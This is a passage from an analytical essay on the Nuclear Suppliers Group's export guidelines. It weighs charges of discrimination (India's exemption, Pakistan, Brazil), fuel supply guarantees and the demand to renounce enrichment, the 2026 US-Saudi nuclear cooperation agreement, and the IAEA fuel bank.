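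The list changed little for treaty parties, which already had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Its main conditions applied to buyers outside the treaty, which had to promise not to use the import, or any material they produced with it, for explosives. They also had to let the IAEA safeguard the import, and could pass it on to another country outside the treaty only under safeguards. They could still keep the rest of their nuclear programmes closed to inspectors. The committee's decisions have no legal force of their own, and each member puts the list into its own export law. Not every revision has tightened the rules. In November 2025, the members clarified that they control heavy water only when it is for use in a reactor.

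India's nuclear test in 1974 exposed the weakness of such promises. India had never joined the treaty, and according to Hibbs it made the device with material it had promised its suppliers to use only for peaceful purposes. The next year Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London. More governments joined them, including some outside the treaty, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). A reprint of the group's first guidelines, *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1978), lists some of the governments that wrote to the IAEA that January, including Belgium and Canada from the Western side of the Cold War and Czechoslovakia and East Germany from the Soviet side.

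These guidelines were the first to put conditions on treaty parties that the treaty itself does not contain. A buyer's government must formally assure the supplier that it will not use the goods for explosives, must protect them physically against theft, and must get the supplier's consent before passing sensitive items to a third country. Hibbs also lists a ban on producing highly enriched uranium and restrictions on enrichment and reprocessing. The group has a reasonable answer to the charge that it wrote these rules only for others. Its account of itself, circulated as the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), points out that members must give the same assurances when they buy, and that most of them are major importers of nuclear goods. But importing members, unlike other importers, also have a say in the conditions.

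The group was then inactive until 1991, when the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq revived it. Iraq, a party to the treaty, had bought industrial goods that were not on the trigger list and used them to build equipment that was. A committee of the 1990 Review Conference had already recommended that suppliers coordinate their controls on goods outside the list, and that they sell only to states with safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The NSG's members adopted both ideas at a meeting in Warsaw in 1992.

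The dual-use list of 1992 covers goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. To buy them, a customer now had to satisfy the supplier's government about more than safeguards. The *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* lists factors for suppliers to consider, including whether the goods will serve an enrichment or reprocessing plant, whether the buyer has ever engaged in clandestine procurement, and whether the recipient government's "actions, statements, and policies" support non-proliferation. The last leaves a lot to their judgement. A member that refuses a licence notifies the others, and they must consult it before they approve a transfer of the same kind. They may still approve it, but one member's refusal can now slow a buyer down in all the other member countries.

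Under the other Warsaw decision, a non-nuclear-weapon state must accept safeguards on all its present and future nuclear activities before it can buy anything on the trigger list. Treaty parties had already agreed to this. For India, Pakistan and Israel the change was drastic, because safeguards on the imported item alone were no longer enough. The text the IAEA published allows exceptions for goods essential to running an existing plant safely, and it exempts contracts drawn up by 3 April 1992. The cut-off spared existing customers the kind of mid-contract change of terms that India had already faced over fuel for its Tarapur reactors.

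This condition has the best claim to wider consent of all the suppliers' additions. The treaty's parties endorsed it at their 1995 conference, according to the group's history, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026). But the states it hurt most were not parties and had no part in that decision.

In 1994 the members added a rule that a supplier should approve an export only if it is satisfied that the sale will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, so a buyer can meet every other condition and still be refused. In 2004 they adopted a "catch-all" rule for unlisted goods that might serve a weapons programme. In 2005 they agreed a procedure for suspending supplies to states in breach of their safeguards agreements. They also began to consider a buyer's own export controls when deciding whether to supply it, so a country that wanted to import reactor equipment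 now needed laws controlling its own exports.

The largest change for treaty parties in good standing came in 2011 and concerned enrichment and reprocessing. Under the earlier guidelines (IAEA 2003), suppliers had only to "exercise restraint" in transferring such technology and encourage buyers to accept an alternative arrangement. Under the text the IAEA has published since, suppliers should not authorise a transfer unless the buyer meets all the listed criteria, the first of which is NPT membership. They should be especially cautious if more than one NSG government has an active refusal against a company or institute in the buyer's country. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann 2025), a study from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, lists the Additional Protocol as another criterion, although the treaty does not require it. A party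 with a spotless record can therefore lose access to this technology if it declines the protocol. The NSG's published history of the group does not mention the 2011 change.

The NSG now has 48 members, which make all the group's decisions by consensus, including who may join. A new member should be able to supply the listed goods or at least have them pass through its territory, so a country with no nuclear industry and no transit trade has little chance of a say in the terms on which it buys. The guidelines do include a promise of access, since suppliers should facilitate peaceful trade unless there is an overriding proliferation risk. But each supplier judges that risk for itself, and a refused buyer cannot appeal to the group, because it does not decide on individual licences.

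### Discrimination, and three cases that test it

The Non-Aligned Movement calls limits on peaceful nuclear trade discriminatory. Every export control treats some buyers worse than others, so the word needs a definition to be useful. A rule *differentiates* when it treats states differently because their behaviour differs in a way that matters to the rule's purpose, and *discriminates* when it does so although their relevant behaviour is the same. A practical test is whether the less favoured state could get the better treatment by doing what the favoured state did.

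Refusing centrifuges to a government that hides nuclear material from inspectors is differentiation, because that government could stop hiding it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between nuclear-weapon states and the rest is discrimination, since no state that first tested a weapon after the 1967 cut-off can join the first group. The treaty's parties accepted that inequality when they signed, but they did not sign the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines.

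**India.** From 1992 the guidelines ruled out new sales of reactors or reactor fuel to India, which had nuclear weapons, remained outside the treaty and had not opened its whole programme to inspectors. In July 2005 the United States and India announced a plan for civil nuclear cooperation, and in September 2008 the group followed the American lead and exempted India. By then India had undertaken to do the following:

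- separate its civil plants from its military ones and put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards
- sign an Additional Protocol for the civil plants
- adhere to the NSG's guidelines and strengthen its own export controls
- support efforts to limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons

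In return, members may sell India listed goods for its safeguarded civil plants, even though India keeps its military plants closed to inspectors. An ordinary treaty party that kept some of its plants closed would breach its safeguards agreement and risk losing its supplies. By the definition above, this difference in treatment is discrimination in favour of a state that stayed out of the treaty.

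India's conduct does differ in that it never promised to open all its plants to inspection, so it breaks no promise by keeping some closed. But this makes matters worse for the treaty, because a government gains nothing by making the promise if it can get the same trade without it. The 1992 condition had prevented such trade. Supporters of the exemption can argue that it brought more Indian plants under inspection. That may well be a good reason for the deal, but it doesn't make the treatment equal.

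Maletta and colleagues report that Pakistan has long complained of special treatment for India. The two countries look alike in several relevant ways. Both have nuclear weapons, held tests in May 1998, remain outside the treaty, and have told the IAEA that they will follow the NSG's guidelines. Suppliers could cite A. Q. Khan's black market in nuclear technology as a serious difference in conduct.

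In 2008 the members listed what India had done and exempted India by name, so Pakistan could repeat every step on the list and still have no claim to the same terms. If they had written a general standard and Pakistan had failed it because of Khan, that would have been differentiation. Because an access bargain is open to a class of states, the exemption was closer to a side payment.

Pakistan has obtained reactors anyway. Hibbs reports that China exported them after Russia had exported some to India, and he treats both countries' exports as failures to comply with the guidelines. The guidelines aren't legally binding, so a buyer's access depends partly on whether it has a friendly supplier. A small developing state with a clean record but no such supplier may fare worse than India or Pakistan.

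The group has treated India and Pakistan the same way on membership. Both have applied, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that members have turned both down because they are not in the NPT. Biswas, writing for India's Observer Research Foundation, reports that some members feared that admitting India would damage the group's credibility, since they had always used the treaty as their reference point. The same worry seems to apply to the exemption, which Hibbs argues broke the link that the full-scope safeguards condition had made between the group's rules and the treaty. Members restored a small part of that link in 2011 by adopting criteria under which, as worded, neither India nor Pakistan qualifies for enrichment or reprocessing technology.

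Brazil is a party to the treaty and a member of the NSG, but it refuses the Additional Protocol. According to Maletta and colleagues, Brazil considers the protocol an unnecessary burden on non-nuclear-weapon states while the nuclear-weapon states do too little to disarm. The 2011 criteria contain an alternative that suits Brazil, allowing a buyer without the protocol to take part instead in a regional system of accounting for nuclear material that the IAEA's Board has approved. Maletta and colleagues say this apparently refers to the agreement under which the IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine agency inspect both countries' plants together.

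The alternative is formally open to any region that sets up such a system, and a country that lets its neighbour's inspectors in has done something that other countries that have not accepted the protocol have not. It is less clear that this is the relevant difference. The protocol is meant to rule out undeclared material, and in that respect Brazil is in much the same position as any other party with full-scope safeguards and no protocol, yet only Brazil and Argentina have a ready alternative.

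Membership probably helped both countries, because the group works by consensus and they could have blocked criteria that shut them out. Egypt, which has also rejected the protocol as a condition of cooperation, is not a member and could not have done so. Brazil's case is the mildest of the three, since other states could in principle copy its arrangement, but it shows how much a state can gain from having a say in the rules.

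### The complaint in NPT meetings and the General Assembly

In working papers for NPT meetings, members of the Non-Aligned Movement argue that limits on peaceful nuclear transfers are inconsistent with Article IV, though the legal reading of that article is disputed. They say the treaty requires only full-scope safeguards, so suppliers should not impose further restrictions on developing countries. They also object to sanctions, which they call "unilateral, politically motivated restrictions". They want governments to deal with proliferation through agreements that all states negotiate rather than guidelines that suppliers write. According to Maletta and colleagues, many developing states regard the NSG as a "cartel".

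The objection about who writes the rules is correct, and the NSG hardly disputes it. In its account for the IAEA, the group acknowledges the concern that outsiders face requirements "made without their participation". It says members understand the reasons for this concern, but insists that they have only been meeting their duties as suppliers. The group could also cite the 2010 Review Conference, which encouraged parties to use "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" in their own export controls. Members take that phrase to include the NSG's guidelines. The Non-Aligned Movement uses very similar words for the universal agreements it wants instead, which probably helps explain how everyone could agree to the conference's wording.

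Treaty parties have also tried to limit what suppliers may do. A committee at the 1990 conference asked the Zangger Committee to ensure that its requirements did not "hamper" parties in acquiring listed items for civil energy. The final document of the 2000 conference extended this request to all supplier arrangements and called for them to be transparent. Suppliers joined that consensus, so they have accepted in principle that their rules can be too restrictive, but neither text includes a way to determine when they are. A committee chair's draft at the 2022 conference went further and encouraged parties to eliminate "undue constraints inconsistent with the Treaty", but that conference ended without agreement.

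China has since taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly, although it belongs to the NSG itself. It sponsored resolutions on "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security" in 2021, 2022 and 2024. In them the Assembly reaffirms a right to benefit from peaceful technology and expresses concern about "undue" restrictions on it. Maletta and colleagues give the votes:

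| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 |
| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 |

Support grew by 27 votes in three years, while the number of votes against stayed the same. In net terms, eight of the added votes correspond to the fall in abstentions and nineteen to states that had not voted in 2021. China seems to have gained support from states that had abstained or not voted, but not from its opponents.

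The language also changed. In 2021 and 2022 the Assembly said that undue restrictions "persist", and in 2024 it said that they were increasing and included coercive measures that violate international law. But its demands on suppliers became softer. The 2022 text called for control arrangements open to participation by all states, while the 2024 text called for arrangements that were "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", which a closed group could accept more easily. China also proposed talks on a universal control framework in 2022 but did not repeat the proposal in its 2024 paper on the subject.

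These votes are a poor measure of how many states feel cheated over nuclear technology. The resolutions also cover the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. Several states and commentators think China's main aim is to discredit American controls on semiconductors. Cuba and Iran used the debate to protest against sanctions. China also lobbied hard. At a summit in September 2024, it and 53 African countries signed a declaration committing them to support the resolution. Some governments may have voted out of conviction and others to please a major lender and trading partner. On Hurd's distinction, only votes cast out of conviction are evidence about legitimacy.

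The list of supporters points the same way. The United Arab Emirates has voted in favour every time, although it has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Yet the resolutions can't be dismissed as a protest by outsiders. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa, all members of the NSG, have supported all three. Brazil, which was then leading the group or had just done so, moved from abstaining in 2022 to voting in favour in 2024. (Argentina went from abstaining to voting against.)

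Suppliers have practical objections to a universal system. The NSG's technical experts revise its lists constantly, and a review that ended in 2013 produced 54 amendments. Maletta and colleagues doubt that a UN body bound to consensus could keep up, and note that many countries would struggle to follow the technology on their own. Hibbs adds that existing controls might lose standing while governments negotiated a treaty, and that the governments might never agree on one. These are good reasons to let specialists maintain the lists, but weaker reasons to let supplier governments decide the political conditions, such as who needs an Additional Protocol, without hearing the states that must meet them.

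### How much suppliers have actually refused

The complaint that matters most to a buyer is that the rules have kept civil technology from developing countries. The NSG denies this. It says that suppliers have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and only where they had good reason to fear a contribution to proliferation, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. This is plausible, because the full-scope safeguards condition targets those states. But the group doesn't collect or publish figures on the licences its members grant or refuse, so nobody outside can check the claim. The 2022 and 2026 editions of its account use the same wording, and neither includes supporting data.

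The best public figures on refusals come from the European Union, whose members all belong to the NSG. In 2022 they refused 813 export licences for dual-use goods of every kind. The EU puts these refusals at 0.04% of the value of all its goods exports to the rest of the world, and concludes that its controls do not hinder legitimate trade. That percentage is much less reassuring than it looks, because the total includes cars, food and other goods that need no licence. If controlled goods made up a fiftieth of exports, a figure chosen only for illustration, the same refusals would come to 2% of controlled trade, which is still small but fifty times larger.

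The EU also doesn't break its refusals down by category, so the 813 may include many nuclear items or hardly any. Because the total covers all destinations, we can't tell from it whether refusals fall mainly on a few countries under suspicion or on developing countries in general, and the average would not reassure a laboratory in one of the affected countries.

Maletta and colleagues cite four studies of why some countries build nuclear power stations and others fail, including one of 166 countries by Neumann and colleagues (2020) and one by Kim (2024) on newcomers that put their programmes on hold. They report that this literature identifies domestic politics and economics, along with shocks such as reactor accidents, as the main causes, and tends not to highlight the NSG or export controls. This counts against the broad version of the complaint, that suppliers' rules are the main reason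 developing countries lack nuclear power, because researchers looking for the causes would probably have noticed.

The study doesn't count against a narrower version of the complaint. Suppliers most want to sell power reactors, and a treaty party with full-scope safeguards can buy them under the guidelines without an Additional Protocol. A complaint about centrifuges, or about industrial machinery with a possible nuclear use, would not show up in a study of who has reactors. And if a study doesn't highlight export controls, that doesn't necessarily mean it measured them and found no effect.

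Maletta and colleagues also mention research that finds more high-technology trade in states that have adopted export controls. They suggest that controls build trust between buyers and sellers, which would mean that controls promote the trade they are accused of blocking. But states that already trade a lot in such goods have more reason to adopt controls, so the trade could easily have led to the controls instead. Their paper, which studies a practice of EU governments, also had EU funding. This is relevant when weighing its findings but is no reason to reject them.

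Even complete figures on refusals would omit applications that were never made. A ministry that expects a refusal, or lacks the resources for years of paperwork, may never apply. A manufacturer may decline an order from a country that its government watches closely to avoid applying for a licence. Such cases would make the true effect of the rules larger than the refusals suggest. But a country may also not have applied because it had no money for a reactor or no use for one, and it would be wrong to blame the suppliers for that. Counting refusals can't separate these explanations, though interviews with would-be buyers might. Maletta and colleagues recommend detailed case studies and want suppliers to publish more about how they apply their controls. Figures on refusals by type of item, with the destination's treaty status and the reason given, would confirm or refute much of the complaint.

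On present evidence, the claim of general denial looks exaggerated for ordinary reactors and fuel. For enrichment and reprocessing, however, the stated policy is to refuse any state that does not meet the criteria. France told an NPT meeting in 2004 that the right of access covers only non-sensitive items, and suggested in the same paper that suppliers might review their rules so as not to be "unduly stringent" about those items. In effect, this offered buyers easier trade in reactors and fuel to compensate for strict controls on enrichment and reprocessing. A buyer who accepts such an offer depends on foreign suppliers for as long as its reactors run, and will want to know what happens if they stop delivering.

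## Fuel supply guarantees and the demand to give up enrichment

A fuel supply guarantee is a promise that a buyer cut off for political reasons will still obtain reactor fuel. Supplier governments have proposed such guarantees since the 1970s, mostly in the hope of stopping the spread of enrichment plants. Some have added a renunciation condition, a term that offers supply only to states that give up enrichment and reprocessing. The case for a guarantee has three steps:

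1. States build enrichment plants because they fear that foreign suppliers will cut off their fuel.
2. A credible guarantee removes that fear.
3. Fewer states will therefore enrich.

### Where the fear came from

In the early 1970s the United States supplied nearly all the enriched uranium that non-communist countries used. In the summer of 1974 its Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new contracts because existing orders already filled its plants' capacity. This left some foreign customers, including Brazil, with only conditional contracts. A year later Brazil signed an agreement with West Germany for up to eight reactors, together with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Brazil's military government had other reasons to want that technology, so the halt in American contracts was at most part of the cause. France and Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, had begun their own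 enrichment projects before 1974, but the halt helped them find customers.

India's grievance concerns two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to fuel them for thirty years and India promised to use no other fuel. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which barred nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. After a grace period, this condition also applied to existing agreements. India refused it, and in 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. India saw this as the United States rewriting a contract halfway through. Defenders of the Act could answer that India had already misused peaceful supplies for its 1974 test.

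The same Act that made India doubt American supply also required the president to negotiate an international fuel authority, whose benefits would go only to states that set up no new enrichment or reprocessing plants under their own control. Congress thus proposed an early version of the demand that states give up enrichment.

Iran's complaint is about Eurodif, a French-led company that built a large enrichment plant in southern France. Mills (2026), in *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal*, traces the dispute to a loan of about $1 billion that Iran made in 1974, which came with a stake entitling it to a tenth of the plant's output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear programme, stopped its payments and asked for its money back. It later wanted the uranium too, but France refused to deliver it. Iran eventually got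 compensation but no fuel, and has cited the affair ever since as a reason for enriching at home.

That argument has weak points. Iran pulled out of Eurodif before France refused to supply it, and the refusal didn't leave any reactor short of fuel, because Iran had no working power reactor until 2011. But Eurodif shows that a share in a plant abroad is worth little to a government that has fallen out with the host country.

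### Other reasons to enrich

Most of the roughly thirty countries with power reactors have no enrichment plant. South Korea, Spain and Sweden have bought their enriched uranium abroad for decades, although a supplier could in principle have cut them off. They either don't much fear a cut-off or fear it less than the cost and diplomatic trouble of a plant. A guarantee would therefore mostly reassure countries that were not going to enrich anyway.

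Many of the countries that enriched uranium had motives that a fuel guarantee doesn't address. Pakistan and North Korea wanted bombs. Brazil's navy wanted fuel for a submarine, and Brazilian governments have treated mastering the centrifuge as a national achievement. Urenco sells enrichment for profit. Japan fits the argument much better, since it has very little energy of its own and has long worried about imports. Iran is hard to classify because its history with Eurodif gives it a reason to distrust suppliers, but Russia has fuelled its only working power reactor, at Bushehr.

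An enrichment plant also gives its owner only partial protection against supply interruptions, because the owner still needs natural uranium and a factory to turn the enriched product into fuel assemblies. A government that worried only about interruptions could store a few years' worth of fuel instead.

A small enrichment plant is also likely to be an expensive way to protect against a fuel cut-off. The industry measures enrichment effort in separative work units. A one-gigawatt reactor that takes 20 tonnes of 4% fuel a year needs roughly 120,000 units, if the plant's waste stream still contains 0.25% uranium-235. Two reactors would need about 240,000, while large commercial plants can each produce several million a year. A country with two reactors would probably pay well above the market price for its own enrichment, unless it found customers abroad. Governments sometimes pay extra for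 security, so poor economics doesn't prove that a government wants a weapon. But the smaller the reactor programme, the less likely it is that fear of a cut-off alone explains the plant.

### The Committee on Assurances of Supply, 1980–87

Governments first tried to agree on general terms of supply at the IAEA. An international study of the fuel cycle ended in February 1980. The IAEA reported that the study's participants thought they had found ways to make supply more secure while minimising the risk of proliferation. The agency's Board then created the Committee on Assurances of Supply to work out the arrangements. Austria welcomed the new committee at the United Nations that year. France told the IAEA's General Conference that it favoured an organised market with guaranteed supply at a reasonable price.

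The committee's procedure made agreement difficult. A United Nations conference paper records that members undertook to make every effort to decide by consensus, which let buyers and suppliers block each other. Members also left their programme of work open-ended, with eight provisional headings. They disagreed most on the main one, the principles of international nuclear cooperation. Buyers wanted an assurance that suppliers would not add conditions to a contract after signing it, while suppliers wanted to remain free to tighten their terms, as the United States had done in 1978.

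In 1987 a delegate at the IAEA's General Conference complained that the committee had failed after more than five years of work. The delegate also said that developing countries benefited less from nuclear energy the more fully they kept their obligations under treaties such as the NPT. The committee stopped meeting that year.

By then, changes in the market had made an agreement much less urgent. Reactor orders had fallen sharply, and new European plants and Soviet exports had left the world with more enrichment capacity than it needed. This surplus was probably more useful to a buyer on good terms with several suppliers than any text the committee could have agreed on, but it did little for a buyer whose suppliers all objected to its policies.

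### Three kinds of offer

Later proposals were more specific about what the buyer had to do in return. They fall into three types:

- **Unconditional supply.** A state can get the fuel whether or not it enriches. The IAEA's own fuel reserve, the subject of the next section, works this way.
- **Supply for abstainers.** A state qualifies for as long as it chooses not to enrich. If it changes its mind it loses the guarantee, but it breaks no promise.
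- **Supply for renouncers.** A state qualifies only if it promises to give up enrichment and reprocessing.

In a speech in February 2004, days after A. Q. Khan confessed to selling centrifuge technology, President George W. Bush proposed that the leading exporters ensure reliable fuel at a reasonable cost for states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. He also wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. A state without such a plant would therefore have lost access to the technology even if it turned down the fuel offer.

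In 2006 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a softer version to the IAEA. If a supplier failed to deliver for reasons unrelated to proliferation, the buyer could turn to the agency, which would check that it qualified and help to arrange deliveries from another supplier. To qualify, a state needed an Additional Protocol and a current policy of not pursuing enrichment or reprocessing, but it did not have to give them up permanently. All six governments making the proposal had enrichment plants on their own territory. The Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for non-proliferation, reported in 2009 that President Obama had endorsed the general approach of having a few countries enrich and giving the rest assurances of fuel.

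The second step of the argument depends on whether buyers find such a guarantee credible, and a fair test is whether it would have helped in the cut-offs they remember. The 2006 terms would not have helped India, because the United States stopped supplying Tarapur on non-proliferation grounds and India did not accept full-scope safeguards. The terms would have done little in 1974, when the main supplier had run out of capacity and few others could replace it. The Eurodif dispute comes closest to the political quarrels the six governments had in mind, but Iran had no reactor to fuel.

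The exclusion for proliferation cases is understandable, since no supplier would promise to fuel a state it suspects of building a bomb. But buyer and supplier are most likely to disagree about the facts in those cases, and a buyer that expects to be accused unfairly gains little from a guarantee that lapses upon accusation. The guarantee would still be useful to other buyers in an ordinary commercial dispute.

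NTI notes that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had already decided, as its own policy, against enrichment and reprocessing. Its agreement with the United States, in force since 17 December 2009, made that choice binding. At a U.S. Senate hearing, one speaker stressed that this was "not merely a pledge", because Article 7 prohibits both activities on UAE territory. The UAE also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before American companies could export nuclear technology to it. People in Washington came to call the combination of the ban and the protocol the "gold standard".

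In return, the UAE got access to American nuclear trade and a stated intention to establish reliable sources of fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009). That intention is weaker than a guarantee and does not oblige any company to deliver fuel. The UAE did obtain one unusual protection, a US agreement that its terms would be no less favourable than those given to any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East.

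Supporters of renunciation point to the UAE as a success, and it has since bought and started up four South Korean reactors without enriching uranium. But the UAE had ruled out enrichment before it signed, so its case is not evidence that an offer of fuel persuades a government to give up an enrichment plant it wants.

### Why states with no enrichment plans objected

Some early fuel bank proposals also required participating countries to give up enrichment, and many of the developing countries that might have used the banks objected, according to the Arms Control Association's *Kazakhstan Approved as Fuel Bank Site* (2015). Few of these countries had any prospect of building an enrichment plant, so they appeared to be refusing a free benefit to protect an option they were unlikely to use.

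Developing states objected to this exchange for several reasons. It was unequal, because the buyer would give up enrichment permanently while the supplier could still change its laws, as Congress had in 1978. Bush's version also limited enrichment to states that had a working plant in 2004. The NPT already had a closed list of nuclear-weapon states, and developing states did not want suppliers to create another closed list. Many also believed that Article IV already left them free to enrich, so trading that freedom for fuel would concede that suppliers could put conditions on it.

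The option to enrich also has some practical value. It gives a buyer a little bargaining power over price, and a country with uranium deposits may hope to sell enriched uranium one day. Canada, a wealthy country that exports uranium, also resisted a permanent ban on enrichment by new countries.

When a large group of states refuses to renounce enrichment, and most of them could not build a plant if they tried, refusal is very little evidence of any one state's intentions. Supporters of the condition can argue that a state that refuses must have some purpose in mind, which would be a good inference if only a few refused. The condition also weakens a potentially useful test of intentions. If a government turns down secure, unconditional fuel and insists on its own plant, other governments have reason to ask why. But when the offer requires renunciation, the government can say that it objects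 to the requirement, and plenty of peaceful states will agree.

The pressure may have backfired. In 2006 Argentina announced that it would revive its enrichment programme, and around the same time Australia and South Africa looked into enriching their own uranium. A government that expects suppliers to bar new countries from enrichment has a reason to start before they do. The timing is only suggestive, because uranium prices were also rising and many people expected a boom in reactor building.

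These objections are evidence about whether governments saw the condition as legitimate. A government with no plans to enrich would have lost little by accepting it, so material interest explains its objection less easily than it explains Brazil's or Iran's. Such a government plausibly objected because it thought the rule was unfair, but it could also have made the same statements out of loyalty to the Non-Aligned Movement or to keep the option of enriching later.

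### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia was once close to the UAE's position. In 2008, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain agreed in preliminary arrangements with Washington not to pursue sensitive nuclear technologies, the Arms Control Association reported the following year. Saudi Arabia then refused to make this commitment binding, and talks on a full agreement went on for more than a decade. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, American officials found it hard to persuade a longtime partner to accept restrictions that other countries did not. The UAE had set a regional precedent, but the Saudis could point to American partners elsewhere that enriched uranium.

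In July 2026 the two governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement without a renunciation. It's usually called a 123 agreement, after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that governs such deals. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) sets out its terms from the documents sent to Congress:

- The two governments will carry out a two-year study of enrichment and conversion. After that, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement if both governments consent in writing.
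- A plant using American technology could enrich to 5%. A further study could raise the limit to 20%.
- Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors will instead get extra access, usually at 24 hours' notice, to the sites where the two countries cooperate.

The association opposes the deal, mainly because it would not give inspectors the extra right they would have under the protocol to look for undeclared work elsewhere in the country.

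Some important terms are still secret. The administration gave Congress two confidential side letters, and press reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years. If that report is right, the United States has secured a delay. President Trump has said that the agreement does not allow enrichment, which is true only in the sense that enrichment would require further American approval.

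Fear of a fuel cut-off does not explain Saudi Arabia's interest in enrichment well. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi-US Nuclear Cooperation Anchors Kingdom’s Economic, Industrial Transformation* reports that the energy minister wants to develop the whole fuel cycle using domestic uranium deposits, and Mills describes an ambition to export fuel. The kingdom is planning only two reactors, so an enrichment plant would need foreign customers to be large enough to be economic. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has also said that his country would acquire nuclear weapons if Iran did, though he says he does not want them. A fuel guarantee does not remove the commercial ambition or the interest in a weapons option. It might even hurt the commercial plan by making it easier for potential customers to buy elsewhere.

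The administration's defenders argue that refusal would have achieved less. *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) notes that Saudi Arabia has long said it could turn to China or Russia, which have different standards. The defenders think it is better to have American engineers in the country and an American veto over the first plant. The Arms Control Association doubts that China or Russia was a real alternative. Neither has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and Russia's state company prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel. The NSG's criteria for such exports should restrain both countries, though the United States has made that argument harder to make by departing from the criteria itself.

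Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies called the deal "a revolutionary new approach" in the Associated Press article *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026). He meant that Washington was willing, at least in theory, to transfer highly sensitive technology without the usual oversight. The United States has never given enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

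The agreement went to Congress on 24 August 2026. In early December the Senate was about to vote on a resolution to block it, and WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reported that the deal would take effect after 14 December unless both houses voted against it. Aides from both parties expected a close Senate vote but doubted that opponents could override a veto. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) says that the Democrats, who won both houses in November, could still make the deal difficult to carry out.

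On 23 July, the day after he announced the deal, Trump wrote that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The agreement that the administration then sent to Congress does not include this condition, but AGSI reports that White House officials still insist on it. Adding a political demand after announcing the deal gives buyers a reason to doubt American promises of supply.

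### Whether one exception unsettles earlier promises

The UAE has the clearest reason to be unsettled by Saudi Arabia's agreement, which has neither a ban on enrichment nor an Additional Protocol. The UAE's own agreement entitles it to terms as good as any neighbour's, but it does not receive better terms automatically. It can ask for consultations on amending the agreement, and Congress would have to review any change. The UAE may not want an enrichment plant. However, the equal-terms clause was part of what it received for renouncing enrichment, so if the United States refused to reopen the deal, similar clauses would be worth less to future buyers.

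The UAE's agreement, rather than Saudi Arabia's, may be the exception. American law sets nine non-proliferation criteria for these agreements, and none requires a country to renounce enrichment permanently. Washington has allowed Japan to reprocess fuel of American origin, and its agreement with South Korea left open a route to enrichment below 20%. In November 2025 Trump dropped the long-standing American opposition to South Korea using that route, though he did not offer American technology. Saudi Arabia could therefore say that the United States had singled it out by demanding the UAE's terms. The 2026 agreement removes that inequality but creates another, between the UAE, which renounced enrichment, and Saudi Arabia, which refused to.

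Saudi Arabia refused to give up the option to enrich, and Washington eventually dropped the demand. The UAE, which accepted the condition, now has four working reactors, while Saudi Arabia has none. A government that mainly wants electricity could still reasonably follow the UAE's example. One that wants enrichment now has good evidence that a sufficiently important partner can wait until Washington drops the condition. A less important partner may conclude, as Pakistan did after India's exemption, that different countries are offered different terms.

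Iran may draw the lesson first. It has long objected to restrictions that other non-nuclear-weapon states do not face, and the Arms Control Association expects the Saudi terms to make it harder for Washington to get Iran to accept an Additional Protocol or the 15 to 20 years without enrichment that Trump has suggested. Iran's record of undeclared work is a good reason to treat it differently, and would by itself justify stricter inspections. But it is harder for Washington to argue that an enrichment plant is too dangerous for the Gulf while it studies where to put one in Saudi Arabia.

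The United States has a more practical difficulty in offering secure fuel as an alternative to enrichment. It has very little civil enrichment capacity and struggles to meet its own needs, and its law will bar Russian reactor fuel later this decade. A buyer that gives up enrichment in return for American supply would be relying on a country that could again be unable to take new orders.

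## Fuel banks as a guarantee without renunciation

A fuel bank is a physical reserve of low-enriched uranium for buyers whose ordinary supply has failed. The IAEA has owned one in eastern Kazakhstan since 2019. Unlike the American offer of 2004, it lets a state buy fuel while building or running its own enrichment plant. The buyer gives up very little, but the guarantee is small, because all the agency's members share a stock that would fill one large reactor once.

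### How the bank came about

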